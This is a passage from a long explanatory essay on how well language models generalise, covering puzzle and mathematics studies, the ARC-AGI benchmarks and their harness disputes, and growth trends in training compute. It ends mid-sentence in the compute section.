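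A pretrained language model had already overcome the length problem. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou and colleagues gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples of how to break commands into parts, and it got at least 99% right on every split of SCAN. With ordinary step-by-step examples, it got only 16%. The ability depended heavily on people showing the model a suitable method. SCAN had also been public for years, so contamination may have helped.

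### Multiplication in many steps

*Faith and Fate* (2023) tested whether language models could carry out procedures with many steps, including long multiplication. GPT-4 correctly answered 59% of problems that multiplied two three-digit numbers. After the researchers trained GPT-3 on a very large number of multiplication examples, it was almost perfect on numbers of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen instead of learning a general procedure.

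One objection is that a model writing a product from left to right has to do most of the calculation before it writes anything, because the first digit can depend on carries from all the others. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) addressed this in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* by training GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with every intermediate step written out, and then gradually removing the steps. The model learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy, while standard training failed beyond four digits.

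The failure on four-digit numbers therefore came largely from the training method rather than a limit of the network. But Deng and colleagues trained the model on nine-digit problems, so their result doesn't show that a network can learn a procedure on short numbers and extend it to long ones. An agent can avoid the problem by running a line of code, which is enough for most users but doesn't settle whether networks can generalise in this way.

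*Faith and Fate* also included a puzzle that researchers have since repeated with newer models. Given a list of numbers, the model has to find the largest total it can make without using two neighbours. In the list 3, 5, 4, 1, the answer is 3 + 4 = 7. Taking the largest number first gives only 5 + 1 = 6. A simple procedure works through the list and keeps the best total so far:

best(i) = max(best(i − 1), best(i − 2) + xᵢ)

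*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reran the experiment with detailed instructions for the procedure in the prompt, to rule out the possibility that models failed because they lacked a correct method. Accuracy still fell as the lists got longer.

### Changed numbers and an irrelevant sentence

GSM1k, the set of newly written school problems, showed that the leading models of 2024 had not simply memorised GSM8K. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper by Apple researchers, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and produced 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Scores varied between versions, and averages were mostly lower than on the original questions. GPT-4o lost less than one point, while some smaller models lost several.

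Chance would produce much of the variation between versions. A model that gets 90% of such questions right would typically score between about 84% and 96% on a set of 100, because the standard error is 3 points. Chance doesn't explain why the averages fell below the original scores, but the new numbers may have made some of the arithmetic harder.

Scores fell much further, by up to 65 points, when the researchers added a sentence that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, lost 17.5 points. In one problem, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The added detail is that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. The answer is still 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and gave 185.

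Leaving out the small kiwis is a mistake, because nothing in the problem suggests that they don't count. But school problems rarely contain useless facts, so assuming that every number matters is usually a good strategy. Some pupils would probably make the same mistake, though the researchers did not test any. The smaller drop for o1-preview suggests that reasoning training reduced this weakness without removing it. The scores can't show how the models of 2026 would do.

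### The Tower of Hanoi and "The Illusion of Thinking"

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks back on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves,

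T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to compare reasoning models with similar models that answered directly. On easy puzzles, the direct models did as well or better while writing less. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Giving the models the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have the same fundamental limits as ordinary ones and reach them only on harder puzzles.

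*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, disputes this interpretation because some of the puzzles were impossible. One puzzle asks the model to get pairs of people across a river under certain rules, which can't be done with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The study still marked models wrong for not solving it. The objection is correct but doesn't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen few river puzzles of that size in training.

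The reply also argues that models ran out of room to write their answers. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the study allowed up to 64,000 per response. If each move takes about ten tokens, a list of moves for 13 disks needs about 82,000, so the model can't finish. But ten disks need only about 10,000 tokens. The limit explains failures on the largest puzzles, but it explains failures at around ten disks only if the models used most of their tokens before writing the answer.

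In the reply's test, several models wrote a correct program for solving the Tower of Hanoi when asked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many textbooks contain such programs. But it does show that a model can have a correct procedure available and still be unable to carry it out step by step for a thousand moves.

Small errors are enough to cause this kind of collapse. The table applies LeCun's formula for compounding errors to moves instead of words, with no chance to recover from a mistake.

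| Disks | Moves | 99% reliable per move | 99.9% reliable | 99.99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The 99% model seems to lose the ability completely between seven and ten disks, but each move is as reliable as before.

### New puzzle experiments in 2026

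*A model of errors in transformers* tested this explanation by asking models for only the opening moves of the ten-disk solution and varying how many they had to give. The researchers also labelled the disks in random order so that a model couldn't copy a memorised list of moves. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, as in the Apple study, and the results fitted a formula in which small random errors accumulate. The researchers take this as evidence that reasoning itself had not failed.

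A good fit shows that small errors could have caused the collapse, but other causes might produce a similar curve. A critic can also reply that noticing a misplaced disk is part of reasoning. People make mistakes in long calculations too, but they can check their work and go back.

*LEAD* (2026) looks more closely at where the mistakes occur. Models receive the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two blocks of pieces, and write down each move and the resulting position. This distinguishes badly chosen moves from good moves recorded wrongly. In one condition, the model sees only the current position and makes a single move, so it doesn't have to track a long history. The number of pieces is a poor measure of difficulty across the two puzzles, because Checkers Jumping with n pieces in each block takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves and so needs 31 pieces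 per block to reach the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk tower.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the experiments to nine families of puzzle and again found that accuracy fell sharply once the solutions became long enough. The models it tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2, came out in 2025, so the study confirms the pattern for an earlier generation but can't show when it ended. Coding agents can run tests as they work and repair what they broke. The puzzle experiments don't allow this, so they isolate the network's own ability better but are a poorer guide to how well it works in practice.

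### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved mathematics problems provide evidence in the opposite direction, because a model cannot have memorised their solutions. But it is hard to be sure that a problem is unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had instead found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website for these problems, did not know about.

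This is less likely with the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, because Bloom selected problems he considered important and difficult, and mathematicians had studied most of them for decades. The models also worked without internet access. A separate program rebuilt each submitted proof and checked that it proved exactly the required statement from Lean's standard assumptions alone.

In the official run, GPT-6 Astra made a single attempt at each conjecture and solved two. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes extra attempts with the same model, many with larger budgets, which brought the total solved to five.

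| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, so luck is a poor explanation for those results. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three different arguments among its solutions to each. The other three solutions depended more on repeated attempts and larger budgets. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. But repeated attempts didn't help with most of the list, as Astra made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures and solved none. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture,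 compared with about $10,000 in the official run.

Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can recognise the one that worked. Lean checked the proofs automatically, so no mathematician had to read the failures. Research in history or medicine has no such checker, so a model with the same success rate would mostly produce plausible work that experts would have to reject. But Lean can also make a mathematician's job harder. An earlier AI proof about distances between points took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. The scores may therefore understate what Astra can do.

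Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4} has this property, as does any longer list of powers of two. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra's proof shows that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ, so the conjecture is false.

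A new theorem can still consist mostly of old ideas. Scientific American describes another of Astra's proofs, whose key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Models may be especially good at this because they are trained on far more papers than any person could read and can keep trying combinations indefinitely. But combining known ideas in a new way is a form of compositional generalisation, and a far more demanding one than interpreting the command "jump twice". Such proofs are hard to reconcile with the claim that networks can only reproduce their training data.

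### OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, OpenAI published solutions to about 9% of the problems. The model's success rate could be higher, because OpenAI released only results it considered significant, or lower, because some proofs may be wrong.

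OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them because one contained a wrong sign and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, the company revised 14 others, and about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the remaining proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

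Outsiders know much less about how the model produced the results. OpenAI says an average result used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation and that nearly every paper came from one agent given one prompt, but it did not publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating this account as unverified until others can use the model. Engadget also says that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them.

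Lean can verify a proof written as code but not a paper's explanation of it, so people still have to check that the two match. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the code, which Lean had verified, did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, so OpenAI may have published two different proofs.

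OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One would disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain logic problems. The Lean proof is public, and the experts examining it include two of the people who formulated the hypothesis. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that they say their involvement does not certify the result. Another result concerns the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles. OpenAI has shown the 1,147-page proof only to a small committee, so it can't yet count as evidence.

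The strongest evidence in the October release comes from problems that OpenAI did not select. Adamczewski and Bloom had fixed their list of conjectures in August. Seventeen of them now have solutions, and the release provided many of these. OpenAI did not work under the benchmark's budget, so the solutions don't establish a success rate, but they make it unlikely that the company simply picked easy or forgotten questions.

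### What a failure on a variant shows

Later systems have fixed the failures on SCAN, and better training has overcome the original difficulty with multiplication. In the experiments published in early 2026, models still made mistakes in long calculations without tools. The irrelevant sentence still caused errors in the first reasoning model, and only repeating the test could show whether it does so in current models.

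A model that had only memorised the answers to a test would score close to zero on a changed version, so a smaller drop doesn't support the common conclusion that the model had only memorised the original. If the score falls from 90% to 80%, most of the ability has carried over. Some of the ten lost points may be due to the new version needing more steps, being ambiguous or, as with the river puzzle, having no solution. The rest show how much the model relied on familiar details.

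A useful comparison would keep the number of steps the same and give both versions of a problem to people as well as models. It would also record the first mistake, since a model that picks the wrong method has a different problem from one that copies a number wrongly at step 600. Each generation of models would need new variants, because developers can train on any famous puzzle. Among the experiments here, the one that adds an irrelevant sentence about kiwis comes closest to this standard, since the extra sentence adds no calculation.

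## The ARC tests of learning new tasks

François Chollet, then at Google, designed a test in which every puzzle has its own rule, because developers can train a model on any famous puzzle. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task says little about a machine's intelligence, because developers can increase that skill with training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game and could probably have learned many other things in the same way, while a chess program may be unable to learn anything else.

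Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice at an unfamiliar task, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

### The formula

In outline, each task contributes this amount to a system's intelligence:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The total is an average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much the evaluator values each one. Chollet measures the last three quantities against the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that program the system already has at the start. Experience is the share it could gain from new, relevant information during practice. Generalisation difficulty is the share that neither the starting system nor the simplest solution to the practice examples supplies:

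difficulty = H(S | T, I)/H(S)

S is the shortest program that solves the task, T is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice examples, and I is the system before practice. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | T, I) is the length of the shortest program that produces S from T and I.

Suppose S is 100 bits long and two systems both reach a skill of 1. The first starts with 20 of the bits, gets 30 from practice and works out the other 50, so it scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second starts with 60, gets 30 from practice and works out the other 10, so it scores 0.1/(0.6 + 0.3) = 0.11. By this measure, the first system is nine times as intelligent as the second, even though they are equally skilled.

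Nobody can calculate such a score for a real system, because there is no general way to find the shortest program. Chollet offered the formula as a guide for research and did not claim it was the only valid definition. The formula also leaves out computing power, which he mentions as a possible addition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence.

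### A small puzzle

Each task in Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), gives the solver a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input and get every square right. In this invented example, 0 is an empty square and the other digits are colours.

| | Example 1, input | Example 1, output | Example 2, input | Example 2, output | Test input |
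|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2 0 0 | 0 0 2 | 0 3 0 | 0 0 3 | 4 0 0 |
| Middle row | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 | 0 0 3 | 0 0 0 |
| Bottom row | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 4 4 0 |

At least three rules fit the first example: mirroring the grid, turning it clockwise, and sliding the coloured squares to the right. Mirroring or turning the second input would leave a 3 in the middle of the top row, so sliding is the only one of the three that fits both examples.

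The bottom row of the test has two coloured squares, but no row in either example does. If squares can't pass through each other, the rows of the answer are 0 0 4, 0 0 0 and 0 4 4. A program that coloured only the last square of each occupied row would also fit both examples, but its bottom row would be 0 0 4. Most people would probably choose the first answer because they expect objects not to vanish. ARC relies on such knowledge that people have from early in life, about objects, counting, simple geometry and goals, and avoids language and facts.

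### Three versions

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and yearly contests.

| Version | What was new | Human performance | Early score | Recent high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | A different rule in every task | 97% and 98% (two testers) | about 20% (2020 contest) | 97.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Several rules to combine in one task | at least two people solved each task | 24% (2025 contest) | 90.4% (July 2026) |
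| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games with no instructions | at least two of ten new players finished each game | 0.5% | 62.7% with a minimal harness; 99.9% with a company's own memory features (September 2026) |

Claude Opus 5 achieved the two July scores, which matched earlier records, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. An ARC-AGI-1 task takes people about 30 seconds on average and an ARC-AGI-2 task takes about 300 seconds, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

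In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid and has up to seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking a square. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. For each level, the score compares the human baseline h, the median number of actions among people who finished the level, with the number a that the model took:

level score = (h/a)², capped at 115%

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. Later levels count for more, so a model that matches the baseline on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 40% for the game. Thinking between moves doesn't affect the score, which measures how much a model has to try out, not how much it computes.

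The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person scores 100%. The baseline leaves out anyone who failed a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### How systems reached high scores

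The winner of the 2020 contest searched through combinations of hand-written operations, much like trying "mirror", "turn" and "slide" on the puzzle above. ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed around 20% or lower until 2024, even though language models were improving quickly on other tests. Three methods then raised the scores.

Test-time training adjusts a network's weights on a new task's examples before the network answers. This method scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks in 2024. Other systems had a language model write many candidate programs, ran them on the examples, and revised the best ones until they reproduced every output. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3, do something similar in words, proposing a rule, checking it and trying again. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning on one task, while Google's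 more thorough Deep Think system used 138,000.

Repeated attempts can be expensive. These are some ARC-AGI-2 results from late 2025 and early 2026.

| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Contest winner, a small model with test-time training | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a program that checks and revises its answers | 54% | $31 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
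| A search system built on GPT-5.2 | 72.9% | $38.99 |

The revising program added 23 points to Gemini's score at 38 times the cost, though the method may cost less than that to run. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which describes the system, reports that 84% of the system's requests to GPT-5.2 failed in a similar run and attributes much of the cost to retries. Prices soon fell, and by summer 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 at a cost per task that Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, calls negligible.

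### Whether the scores meet Chollet's standard

Chollet's rules allow long reasoning, because his formula counts information and not computation. But extra training on similar puzzles breaks the rules, because it adds experience that the test can't detect. Chollet wanted a test that was impossible to practise for, but a language model can invent ARC-style tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the results millions of times.

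The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not companies intended it. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of plain numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from practice.

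Some much weaker systems come closer to the standard. CompressARC, a network with just 76,000 weights, starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. That is a poor score, but CompressARC has so little prior knowledge and experience that its efficiency in Chollet's sense could be higher than a frontier model's.

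Targeted practice may also have helped on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the test's format became public, raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July 2026. It improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, and did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unusual way. According to The Decoder, Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, although they don't show what Anthropic used.

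*Continual-ARC* (2026) tests whether a model gets more efficient as it solves more tasks. With one method of storing what it had learned, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro spent less than a copy without memory when repeating tasks it had already seen: 37% less on ARC-AGI-2 and 13% less on ARC-AGI-3. It saved nothing on new tasks from either test. The result covers only one model and the simpler learning methods, but it matters because Chollet's definition is about learning that transfers to new tasks.

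### One model, two scores

OpenAI had objected to the ARC-AGI-3 harness in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of moves and its own brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories instead of cutting them off, a method called compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

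Chollet replied that harnesses custom-made for the benchmark were unacceptable, but that general settings available to every customer were fair if testers reported them along with the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation then tested GPT-6 Astra in September with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games, which are not published, and the cost of each full run, rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars.

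| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with its memory intact than at the highest setting without it. The Adapter also cost less at every setting, presumably because the model did not have to keep rediscovering the rules. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because without private reasoning it put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness kept.

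OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize agreed that Astra had passed the human baseline for efficiency, since with the Adapter at maximum effort it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than machines. It called the result progress towards generalisation but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

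The 99.9% score seems the fairer comparison with people, who remember why they made their last move. The Standard score is more useful for comparing companies' models, since every model gets the same memory. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

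Astra cost much more than human players. Its 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the semi-private set, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 per attempt, plus small bonuses for success.

Scores with purpose-built harnesses are harder to interpret. Strands Agents claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, but nobody has verified this. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports 63.5% on the 25 public games for an agent built to play them. The foundation never counts scores on public games, and to show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

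### Moving goalposts

Critics say that whenever models master one version of ARC, the foundation publishes a harder one and says that AGI is still some way off. In 2019 Chollet answered an older form of this complaint, that people stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. He replied that playing chess was evidence of intelligence only in people, because they have to learn it. That reply defends abandoning chess as a test, but ARC was meant to measure intelligence in machines too. Chollet suggested that a program with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, although he called this claim highly speculative.

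The foundation replies that each version isolated a distinct missing ability. The evidence supports this well for ARC-AGI-1. As of March 2026, even the latest language models without reasoning training still do poorly on it, so it measured a change that did not come from larger models alone. ARC-AGI-2 looks more like a harder test of the same ability. It has the same format with longer chains of rules, and the methods that worked on the first version also worked on the second.

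ARC-AGI-3 did measure something new, since Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and only 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. But some of what looked like a missing ability was the result of the harness removing the model's memory. Memory was not the whole problem in March, when a harness built by Duke University researchers raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation's change of policy on harnesses also counts against the charge, because it made the test easier for AI companies to pass. At launch the foundation ruled out harnesses for official scores, but it now reports results with and without them.

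It also said at launch what beating ARC-AGI-3 would require, and accepted in September that Astra had done it. It has never named a score that would count as reaching AGI. The ARC-AGI-3 paper calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target", and says new versions must follow as AI improves. This is consistent, because a system that can learn anything a person can should pass every such test. But a low score can then count against a claim of AGI while a high one can never establish it, so a record on any single version is weak evidence for either side.

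This criticism may apply more to the next version, for which ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself. Few people could pass either kind of test, whereas every version so far has used tasks that some untrained people could do in minutes.

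## Growth in training compute and its physical and financial limits

Training AlexNet in 2012 took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, or roughly a billion times as much. Developers achieved this increase by using more chips, faster chips and longer training runs. Further growth depends on electricity, chip factories, money and the minimum time that each training step takes.

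### How researchers estimate training compute

For each token of training text, a language model does about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as much again. A model with N weights (also called parameters) that trains on D tokens therefore needs about

C = 6 × N × D

Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Multiplying 6 × parameters × tokens gives an estimated training compute of 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. For models that use only part of their weights for each token, the parameter count in this formula includes only the active weights.

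The other main method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach during training. It falls below 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts it at 30–50% for large runs. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", estimated AlexNet's training compute in two ways. Counting operations gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Multiplying the combined peak speed of two GPUs by 5.5 days of training and 33% utilisation gave 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

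Both methods need details that the leading companies now mostly keep secret. Epoch AI's table of training compute ends in September 2025 and has no entry for GPT-5, which came out a month earlier. Researchers can still guess a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know, but these guesses are useless for studying how compute affects scores. Epoch AI gives its most speculative estimates, including the one for GPT-4, a 90% range of a factor of 31 in either direction. The central estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the range runs from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶.

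Reinforcement learning makes the training compute of 2026 models even harder to estimate, because outsiders rarely know how many attempts a model made during training. Generating each token of an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per active weight, before counting the compute used to update the weights.

### Why the published trends differ

OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) found a doubling time of about six months for most models. Before 2010, compute had doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace at which computer chips were improving.

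| Source | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 large systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 11× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 ordinary-sized models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 very large models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | 428 notable models | since 2010 | 5.6 months | 4.4× |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

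Much of the difference comes from a few very large systems. Starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, some companies trained models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other developers used. OpenAI fitted a single trend to all the systems in its dataset, so this jump looked like faster growth. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate trend to the largest models, although they were not confident that these formed a distinct group.

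The size of the increase in compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, is also in doubt. OpenAI calculated that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Epoch AI's table lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, which is only about 1,400 times as much. The lower figure may leave out the compute used to simulate games for training data, which Epoch AI noted in 2024 was most of the program's compute. The lower figure implies a doubling time of just under six months between the two systems.

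Epoch AI's two current growth rates for training compute describe different groups of models. The 4.4× rate covers notable models of all sizes, though the regression on the same page gives 4.7×, with a 90% range of 4.3 to 5.2. The 5× rate covers language models that were among the five largest at their release, and Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 6. The growth rate also depends on the starting date. Training compute for notable language models as a whole grew 9.5× a year from mid-2017 to 2024, partly because these models started small and were catching up with the largest systems in other fields.

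Training compute for the largest models has grown roughly 4 to 5 times a year. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the average was 4.2 times a year. The faster trend OpenAI had identified, a doubling every 3.4 months, did not last. If it had continued after AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of July 2025 would have used nearly 50,000 times as much compute as Grok 4. A month after OpenAI's analysis, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) argued that growth at that pace would soon become unaffordable.

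### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts, using models that were among the ten largest at their release. Each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69, training time by 1.53 and chip speed by 1.41. These multiply to 3.6, somewhat less than the measured total of 4.2, because developers did not disclose all three numbers for every model. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about two-fifths of the growth, longer training for a third and faster chips for about a quarter.

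Longer runs will probably stop contributing first. Suppose a company wants to finish a model by a fixed date. An earlier start gives it more training time but commits it to older algorithms and chips. If a run lasts L years, its value is then proportional to

L × e^(−kL)

where k is the combined rate of improvement. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar, so k = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40. The best length is 1/k, or 8.6 months. The longest runs should reach that length around May 2027, though the 90% range extends from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have added a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Without it, growth of 5 times a year would fall to about 3.6, unless companies added chips faster to compensate.

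### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* forecast that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. It left open whether companies would choose to pay for one. The researchers estimated the largest run that each constraint on scaling would allow by 2030. They also examined training data, which they did not expect to be the first limit.

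| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a network of sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Delay within the run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Going from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10²⁹ is an increase of 400 times. At 5 times a year this takes

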